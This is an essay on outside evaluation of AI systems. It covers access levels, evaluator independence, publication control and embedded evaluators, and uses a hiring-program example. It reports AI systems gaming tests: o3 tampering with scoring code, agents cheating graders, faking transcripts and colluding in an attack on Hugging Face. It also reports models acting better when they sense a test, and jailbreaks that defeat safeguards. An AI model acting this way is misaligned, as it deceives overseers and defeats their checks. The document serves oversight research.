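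Fine-tuning lets an outside expert test how a hiring program might change after an employer buys it. Researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples, so an employer that fine-tuned the program on its own records might bring back a bias that the AI company had trained away.

Grey-box access already saves a lot of work. Suppose that the program answers "yes" or "no", and that for one application the probability of "yes" is 62 percent with a man's name and 58 percent with a woman's. With black-box access, the evaluator would have to run both versions many times and count. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, she would need about

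n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. That comes to about 2,350 runs of each, for a single application. If the company shows her the model's log-probabilities, which record how likely each possible next word was, she can read both numbers after one run.

White-box methods have limits too. A probe can be too simple to find information that is in the model, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thoroughly analyzing how a large model works remains an unsolved problem.

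The case for letting outside experts look inside models has become stronger since 2024 because some models now distinguish tests from real use and behave better in tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers deleted the passages of reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages in a companion test, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

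Reading the model's reasoning catches only some of these cases. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in the activations of its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 percent, while the written reasoning mentioned a test at a rate of 0.8 percent. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this, but its figures show that a clean black-box result can be misleading.

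### Outside-the-box access

To find out what the company knew about the hiring model, the evaluator needs records and people to question, because the weights don't contain that information. She might learn that the company had trained the model on an employer's past decisions, most of which favoured men, or that its own testers had found a gap and a manager had released the model anyway. Casper and colleagues argue that this kind of access makes it easier to hold developers accountable, because evaluators can see why they made their choices and how they responded to bad results.

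The outside evaluator can also use records to improve her other tests. If the records show that the internal testers compared only names, she can spend her time on career breaks. The developer's fine-tuning code can save her weeks or months of work. But she can't learn from records alone how the program treats a new application, so she also needs access to the model.

An outside expert with access to everything the company has still could not settle what "does not discriminate" means. Suppose a job requires a licence, which 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants hold. A program that recommends exactly the licensed applicants treats equally qualified people alike, but it recommends 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether the job really needs the licence, which the expert cannot learn by inspecting the program. She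 also cannot learn from the company's files whether employers follow the recommendations or overrule them.

### Downloadable weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, which gives outsiders white-box access without asking. Evaluators can run the model on their own computers and keep their test questions private, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals*. They can also probe it, fine-tune it and repeat each other's experiments. This work can teach them something about closed models too. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

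The weights do not include the training data. Researchers have extracted fragments of training text from some models, but nobody can recover a list of sources from the weights. This is why DeepSeek and Alibaba could publish their models and still score poorly on transparency. A developer that publishes weights may also withhold its training code, internal test results and earlier checkpoints. The Allen Institute's OLMo models are unusual because their training data is published too.

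If the hiring company had built its program on a downloadable model, an outsider could study the original model in detail. But she could not see how the company had fine-tuned it, whose hiring decisions it had used to do so, or what filters it had added, and the discrimination might come from any of these.

Criminals can download weights too, and a developer cannot take back weights it has released. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails. Its creator claimed to have made it by fine-tuning an open model on malicious material.

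### Separating access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, because an evaluator can have deep access to a model but only three days to use it. The paper combines these into three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the one before.

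| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; several checkpoints; a version without safety training; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions; the company's statements about its own tests; a description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Detailed testing methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
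| AL3 | Activations, gradients and direct testing of the filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to make the European Union's Code of Practice more concrete, since it calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they admit others may read the code differently.

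Some evaluators have had less time than even AL1 calls for. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and find only obvious problems. If a test fails for a technical reason, they may not have time to fix and rerun it.

More model access, information or time only partly makes up for a lack of the others. Log-probabilities help an evaluator who is short of time because she needs fewer runs, but a thousand pages of internal reports won't help much if she has no time to read them. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

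Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have told outside evaluators more about its training data than the description of topics that AL1 requires. Evaluators knew little more about the data than readers of the public summaries.

Accounts differ on how often outsiders get white-box access to closed models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it. In November, Trask and colleagues wrote that many evaluators require and receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. Both accounts may be right if such people count as insiders.

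### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much to trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) for this purpose. OpenAI disbanded lead author Miles Brundage's readiness team in 2024, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models.

They argue that public transparency alone cannot show whether a company's safety claims are true. Some details should stay confidential, such as how a company protects its model weights from theft, and others mean little to non-specialists. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test along with its score, and readers cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

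The argument is convincing as a reason to withhold security details, but weaker for a list of training websites, which a journalist or novelist could use without expert help. It also requires the public to trust the auditor instead of the company, so a reader needs to know how far the company could have fooled the auditor, a question the assurance levels address.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they can still miss |
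|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, mostly with black-box access and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Spend months with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews; repeat some of the company's tests | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
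| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years with white-box access to all its models | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, assuming that the company may be trying to deceive them | Hidden training runs and systems | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the hiring program could report that three weeks of testing had found no difference between its results for men and for women. At AAL-2, she could add that she had repeated the company's bias tests, got the same results, and confirmed that managers had followed the release rules. She would still be assuming that nobody had hidden worse results from her.

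Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They guess that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 during 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested heavily.

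### When the test takes place

Most outside testing happens shortly before release, on a nearly finished model. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for months, sometimes with fewer restrictions and more powerful tools than customers will get. An outside test just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

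The gap between the models outsiders can examine and those companies have internally may be growing. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, reports that the companies' most powerful models were not on public sale at the end of June, and offers one person's guess that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Any such lag means that the most capable systems get the least outside scrutiny.

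Testing only the final checkpoint also doesn't show how training changed the model. Apollo Research points out that safety training can stop a model from expressing a harmful tendency without removing it. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may not find that tendency. One with access to earlier checkpoints could look for it by comparing the model before and after safety training, as an expert could have done with LaMDA.

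A drawback of testing earlier is that the company may keep changing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version an evaluator gets 20 business days before release may differ too much from the one the public receives.

A system can keep changing after release. If an employer connected the hiring program to a search engine, the program would begin to use applicants' social media pages, which no auditor had tested it on. The audit would then be out of date, even though the weights had not changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happened, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

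They also warn that auditors may examine the wrong system. A developer may run internal research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for single customers at the same time. A good report on its best-known product is accurate about that product, but the riskiest version may be one the auditors have never heard of.

### Theft of the weights

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted it on a public file-sharing network.

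In a Google-supported study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of different kinds of access. They rate the ability to modify a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Sending queries is among the safest, though a competitor can still train an imitation on the answers. The ratings are based on workshops with experts, not records of actual thefts by evaluators.

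One answer is to let evaluators study the weights in secure rooms on the developer's premises, as Casper and colleagues suggest. They compare these rooms to the nuclear sites that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to read each other's confidential files. In January 2026, this was still only a proposal for white-box study of closed AI models. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much closer access.

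Evaluators could also inspect a model remotely. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommends a "research API", which would let outsiders run a wider range of experiments while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Parts of this exist, since OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some models remotely. Full inspection is harder to make safe because it can reveal the weights. One layer of a model multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W, and someone who sees enough pairs of x and Wx can solve for W, as with simultaneous equations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a design for limiting what evaluators can take away without making their work impossible.

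### A private test of Gemini

Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, have tried a narrower kind of remote testing on a commercial model. They wanted to keep the weights secret from the evaluators and the test questions secret from Google, so the questions could not leak into later training. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read.

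1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. The enclave starts up, encrypts everything in its memory, and sends both parties a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. Each party compares the fingerprint with that of the publicly available software it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
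4. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions. Either can hide parts of its own code from the other, but the hidden parts may use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2, a small and long-obsolete model, and five rows of test data. The 2026 trial ran private safety questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including a set from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the local context.

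This would solve one problem with the hiring program, because the company could not prepare for questions it had never seen. But the evaluators in the pilot got scores and did not inspect the model's internals, so the other weaknesses of black-box testing remain. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the chip's manufacturer and the owner of the computers will not conspire against the evaluator. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran the enclave, so the manufacturer was the evaluators' only independent safeguard.

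### Leaks, misuse and the cost to staff

An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the practice of "clean teams" from mergers, so that people who see confidential material take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A company can also divide the work so that no single evaluator sees everything, and issue passwords that expire when the work ends. Other industries use these measures routinely, but in AI they are still mostly recommendations. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than evaluators, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. Secrecy agreements help with both groups, but they can also restrict what evaluators publish.

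A more specific worry is misuse, because evaluators often need a version of the model without its safeguards, and a dishonest one could use it to plan a cyberattack. The proposed answer is tiered access, in which the company vets people before giving them more powerful versions. OpenAI has tried this since February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security researchers, but it does not cover other kinds of testing. Outside that programme, access has depended on the company and the model. Comments on *Model access for third-parties* report that the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release, but that Apollo Research had no version of Anthropic's Fable without the model's restrictions on AI research.

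Outside testing also takes up the time of a developer's staff, who have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate every test from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate testing. Neither would shorten the test. Twenty business days is about four weeks, or a quarter of the roughly 110 days between major releases. A developer that waited for the results each time would lose much of its lead over a competitor that didn't wait.

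## Who chooses the outside experts and controls what they publish

A company can show an outside expert everything and still control what the public learns from her. Suppose the maker of the hiring program lets an evaluator inspect the program's weights, read internal reports and question staff, and she finds that the program marks women down. If her contract lets the company block publication, job applicants may never hear about it.

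An evaluator's independence from a company depends on whether the company chose her, whether she relies on its fees, whether she decides what to test and for how long, and whether she can report her conclusions without its approval. She may be independent in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a government institute may take no money from a company but get too little time with its model, and a company's paid consultant may have a contract that lets her publish whatever she finds.

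### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. OpenAI invites the testers, so it controls selection. It offers all of them payment, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers who hope to be invited again still have a reason not to offend it.

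OpenAI lets some outside teams use their own methods to study a risk such as hacking, in what it calls independent evaluations. In a methodology review, outside reviewers comment on OpenAI's experiments without running their own. OpenAI also asks specialists, such as biologists, to try a model on tasks from their field and rate how much it helps.

OpenAI's strictest terms for outside testers cover publication. Testers sign a nondisclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval to publish anything about the work. The company reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review can catch honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say when it and the testers disagree about what a test showed.

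OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers unreleased models and their outputs, the testers' own work, and the terms of the contract. One published clause ends most secrecy after two years and exempts non-commercial research on models the public can already use. The tightest restrictions therefore apply to models OpenAI has not released, including any that its staff already use. Testers could not have revealed these terms without permission, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them.

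### Control over scope and time

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, which would let criminals fine-tune it. The company first fine-tuned the model itself on biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI then asked several outside groups to review its method, including METR, a research non-profit that studies what AI systems can do without human help.

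OpenAI decided what the review would cover. It wanted recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved its tests or added new ones, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and considered six urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight. Because of the review, OpenAI trained the model on exercises closer to a biology test that METR considered especially important. METR also wanted to know what results would lead OpenAI to put a model in its "High" category of dangerous capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them.

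Companies also restrict evaluators' methods by limiting their time. OpenAI reports that METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, with access to some of the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues have since recommended at least 20 business days. METR still found that o3 cheated in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task by tampering with the scoring software so that its own code appeared to run faster.

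A checkpoint may also differ from the released product. The Decoder quotes a former technical employee who considers it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models. It also quotes OpenAI's reply that the two are nearly identical. An evaluator who never receives the final model cannot check OpenAI's claim.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with its own budget, but in April 2026 it was unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had tested the model's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and that other outside testers had confirmed this. The company was entitled to release the model without the institute's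 verification, and did so. The final safeguards may have worked, but the public had to rely on the company's account.

### What a company may remove

OpenAI's review of METR's gpt-oss report led to one material edit. METR had compared the published research paper with an earlier draft while discussing OpenAI's answer about thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR did so, disclosed the edit in a footnote and reported that its conclusions had not changed. The cut was small, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly met, and readers cannot judge the significance of the missing comparison.

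METR also withheld some material from its report on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sato, writing for METR in an online discussion, said it had left out longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of assurances OpenAI had given, and some context about an interim report. He said the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

By June 2026 METR had much deeper access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also told it about incidents inside the company. METR published the unflattering finding that it had detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

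The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement.

OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for secrets and leave METR's judgements alone, and METR reports that OpenAI kept to it. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it thought the work was a worthwhile trial of how such evaluations could run.

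METR said that its first tests, of GPT-4 and an early version of Claude in 2023, were not audits, because it had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version.

Under terms like these, deeper access can make an evaluator less free to publish. A researcher who uses only the public version of a model can describe its behavior without anyone's permission. But if her argument depends on an internal incident report, the company can veto it, so the company has the most power to suppress findings that require inside access.

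### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic's agreements with METR raise a related difficulty. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low, but bases this partly on evidence that the public cannot read.

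METR saw the unredacted report and a critique of it by another team at Anthropic. It also gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no one had trained the model to conceal dangerous abilities. METR published the checklist but was not allowed to publish the answers. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

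METR's questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reader of the published version could not have obtained that correction, because she would not have seen the original answer or had any right to question it.

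Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had redacted. METR reported that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked them accurately, and that most concerned training methods that competitors could use. This at least lets readers learn from someone outside the company what kind of information is missing. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing.

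METR was more critical in May 2026, when it examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published an updated review but advised readers to consult the original.

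A company-selected evaluator can criticise the company in public, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the private evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that evidence included five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. A second evaluator could check METR's reading of this material, but only if Anthropic gave them access.

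### Refusing payment

METR protects its independence partly by refusing money. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and reviews, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR also turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, but it still needs their cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. All four companies took part in this pilot, but any of them can decline to take part next time. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions.

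Evaluators that refuse payment from the companies they examine also have to find donors. OpenAI reasonably argues that the field needs stable funding, but fees from those companies are only one possible source.

### Researchers whom no company has invited

Many researchers test AI products without an invitation, through ordinary customer accounts. They choose their own questions and can publish without sending the company a draft. They usually have only black-box access, which the company can revoke.

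In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied how six developers treated outside researchers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Four of the six offered researchers free or cheaper use of their models, but applicants had to describe themselves and their plans, and it was often unclear how the companies chose among them. A company could favour research that suited its own priorities or turn down a project that might embarrass it. Even Britain's government institute had failed to get early access to some models, despite the companies' voluntary promises.

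Harrington and Vermeulen also found that researchers could not always tell which version of a model they were testing, or whether the company had changed its filters in the meantime. A company can then respond to a bad result by saying the product has changed, and the researcher cannot repeat the test on the old version.

Researchers can also lose their accounts. To test whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, so her requests look like a criminal's to the company's monitoring software. Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without refunds, belonging to researchers investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also suspended accounts used for public-interest research, although such suspensions seemed fairly rare.

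The legal risk is harder to measure. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation and lets companies sue for certain losses. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and the Justice Department has said that it will not prosecute security research done in good faith. A researcher who types a forbidden request into her own account may only have broken the terms of service. But no court had settled the point when Harrington and Vermeulen wrote, and the Justice Department's policy does not stop a company from suing. They cite no lawsuit against an AI safety tester, but they worry that uncertainty alone deters people, particularly those whose findings would threaten a company's interests.

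*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two promises companies could make to reduce these risks. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who test its system in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to shut down their accounts. Researchers could register their plans in advance, so that the company could check suspicious accounts against them. They could also appeal mistaken suspensions.

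Criminals might register too, but a company could still act against anyone whose behaviour did not match their plan. If the company decides who counts as a good-faith researcher, however, it regains control over selection, so Longpre and colleagues favoured independent reviewers. Protecting researchers' access is technically feasible. In 2023, four developers supplied models for a public testing event and set them up so that participants would not lose access for entering harmful prompts.

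A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a system modelled on software security. Researchers would fill in a standard report covering the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, including bias and dangerous advice, and protect the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

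Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. By August 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere were paying outsiders for reports of security flaws, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for security research, and it was unclear whether any company protected safety research to the same extent. In April 2026 OpenAI began offering rewards for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards. Such a programme is useful, but the company chooses the subject, so this one does not pay a researcher who finds bias in hiring software.

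The broadest promise is in the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice. Companies that signed its safety chapter, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed not to retaliate by legal or technical means against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The promise mainly covers evaluators to whom a company has given access, so it offers less protection to someone with an ordinary account. Meta declined to sign the code.

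### Safeguards in financial auditing

An examiner can be useful even if the company she examines pays her. Companies on American stock exchanges pay the accountants who audit them, and investors rely on the results. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from selling it other services. Lawmakers responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted such sales and created a public board to inspect auditors.

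The table compares the American rules with what AI evaluators could count on before their open letter and the new agreements of late 2026.

| Independence | Auditors of American listed companies | Evaluators of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor; a company that changes auditors must announce it and disclose recent disagreements | The developer usually chooses, and can stop inviting an evaluator without explaining why |
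| Money | The company pays, but the auditor may not also keep its books or sell it various other services | Some evaluators take fees and others refuse them; no common rule limits other business with the developer |
| Method | Auditors follow public standards, and a public board inspects their work | The two sides negotiate scope, access and time for each test |
| Publication | The company must file the auditor's opinion with its annual accounts | The developer often has a contractual right to approve the report |

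The difference is greatest in publication. An auditor may keep a client's secrets, but the client cannot omit the auditor's opinion when it publishes its annual accounts in the required form. An AI company could accept a similar rule without waiting for better science. It could still remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it would give up the right to block the evaluator's overall conclusion.

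Standards for evaluation methods will take longer to establish. Accountants broadly agree on what an audit must include, whereas METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. Careless auditors can also face lawsuits from investors and penalties from regulators, while careless AI evaluators mostly risk their reputations.

Rules on independence do not make an auditor competent or sceptical, and financial audits still fail. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved its books for years.

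Better evidence on how choosing and paying auditors affects their reports comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result does not show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

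AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. However, few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, whereas many firms can do the routine work of measuring smoke from a chimney. Until more organisations can test these models, the independent body will have little choice about whom to assign.

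## Embedded evaluators: the test of autumn 2026

METR is one of the few organisations that can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI asked it to investigate what a large group of AI agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face the month before. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing and running programs. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and within weeks the heads of several AI companies were calling for outsiders to do this regularly. Outsiders who work inside a developer, with access approaching an employee's, are usually called embedded evaluators.

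### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises, each in its own closed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and helped one another cheat. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. The most common motive in the reasoning they wrote as they worked was to learn how the marking software worked so they could trick it.

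These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its contributors were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They say in their opening passage, reprinted by the blog beSpacific (2026), that they had six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. METR took no fee, which is its usual practice.

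The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Without access to the main model, the investigators could not rerun it with one detail changed, as an evaluator might have done with LaMDA, so they had to infer its motives from what it had written at the time.

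Three people could not carefully read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they used AI models for much of the reading. This cost OpenAI about $400,000 at its public prices. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case an AI summary misleadingly understated a deceptive act, although the investigators had no specific evidence that this was intentional. The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. Some agents had experimented with making a transcript show false results, and Greenblatt counts more than 96 transcripts with such fakes, over 7 percent of the total. All the fakes he and his colleagues saw were crude and easy to notice. They saw no successful change to the underlying records, but a skilful one would have been harder to detect.

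OpenAI's agreement with the investigators also limited what they could examine. They could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated in the attack, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. Nearly all their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had used similar unauthorised boards during training from May onwards and that its systems remained compromised after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

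In July, according to The Decoder, METR proposed that investigators of serious incidents should establish the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. At OpenAI, METR could examine the motives but not how the agents' training had produced them.

OpenAI had the right to redact the investigators' report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on theirs, but they did not see it beforehand or check its claims. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two reports. Mowshowitz, a commentator, wrote that OpenAI's mostly confirmed what he already knew and left his main questions unanswered, while METR's astonished him. He is only one reader, but his comparison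 suggests that outside investigators with access to a company can tell the public more about its systems than the company does. The investigators were still limited to questions OpenAI had agreed to, which did not include whether it had fixed its security.

### The September pledges and the open letter

Testing the finished product would have come too late to catch this behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside a company, partly because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on its model. For example, they depend on whether its monitoring covers every use and how its staff respond to an alarm.

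In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. They presented this as the first step in a larger plan to pace the development of the most advanced models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on company decisions.

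The phrase "employee-like" settles very little. A payroll clerk and a senior safety researcher are both employees, and a company that is worried about leaks may not let either of them see everything. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to pin the idea down in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

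1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
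4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or in other ways. Their funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
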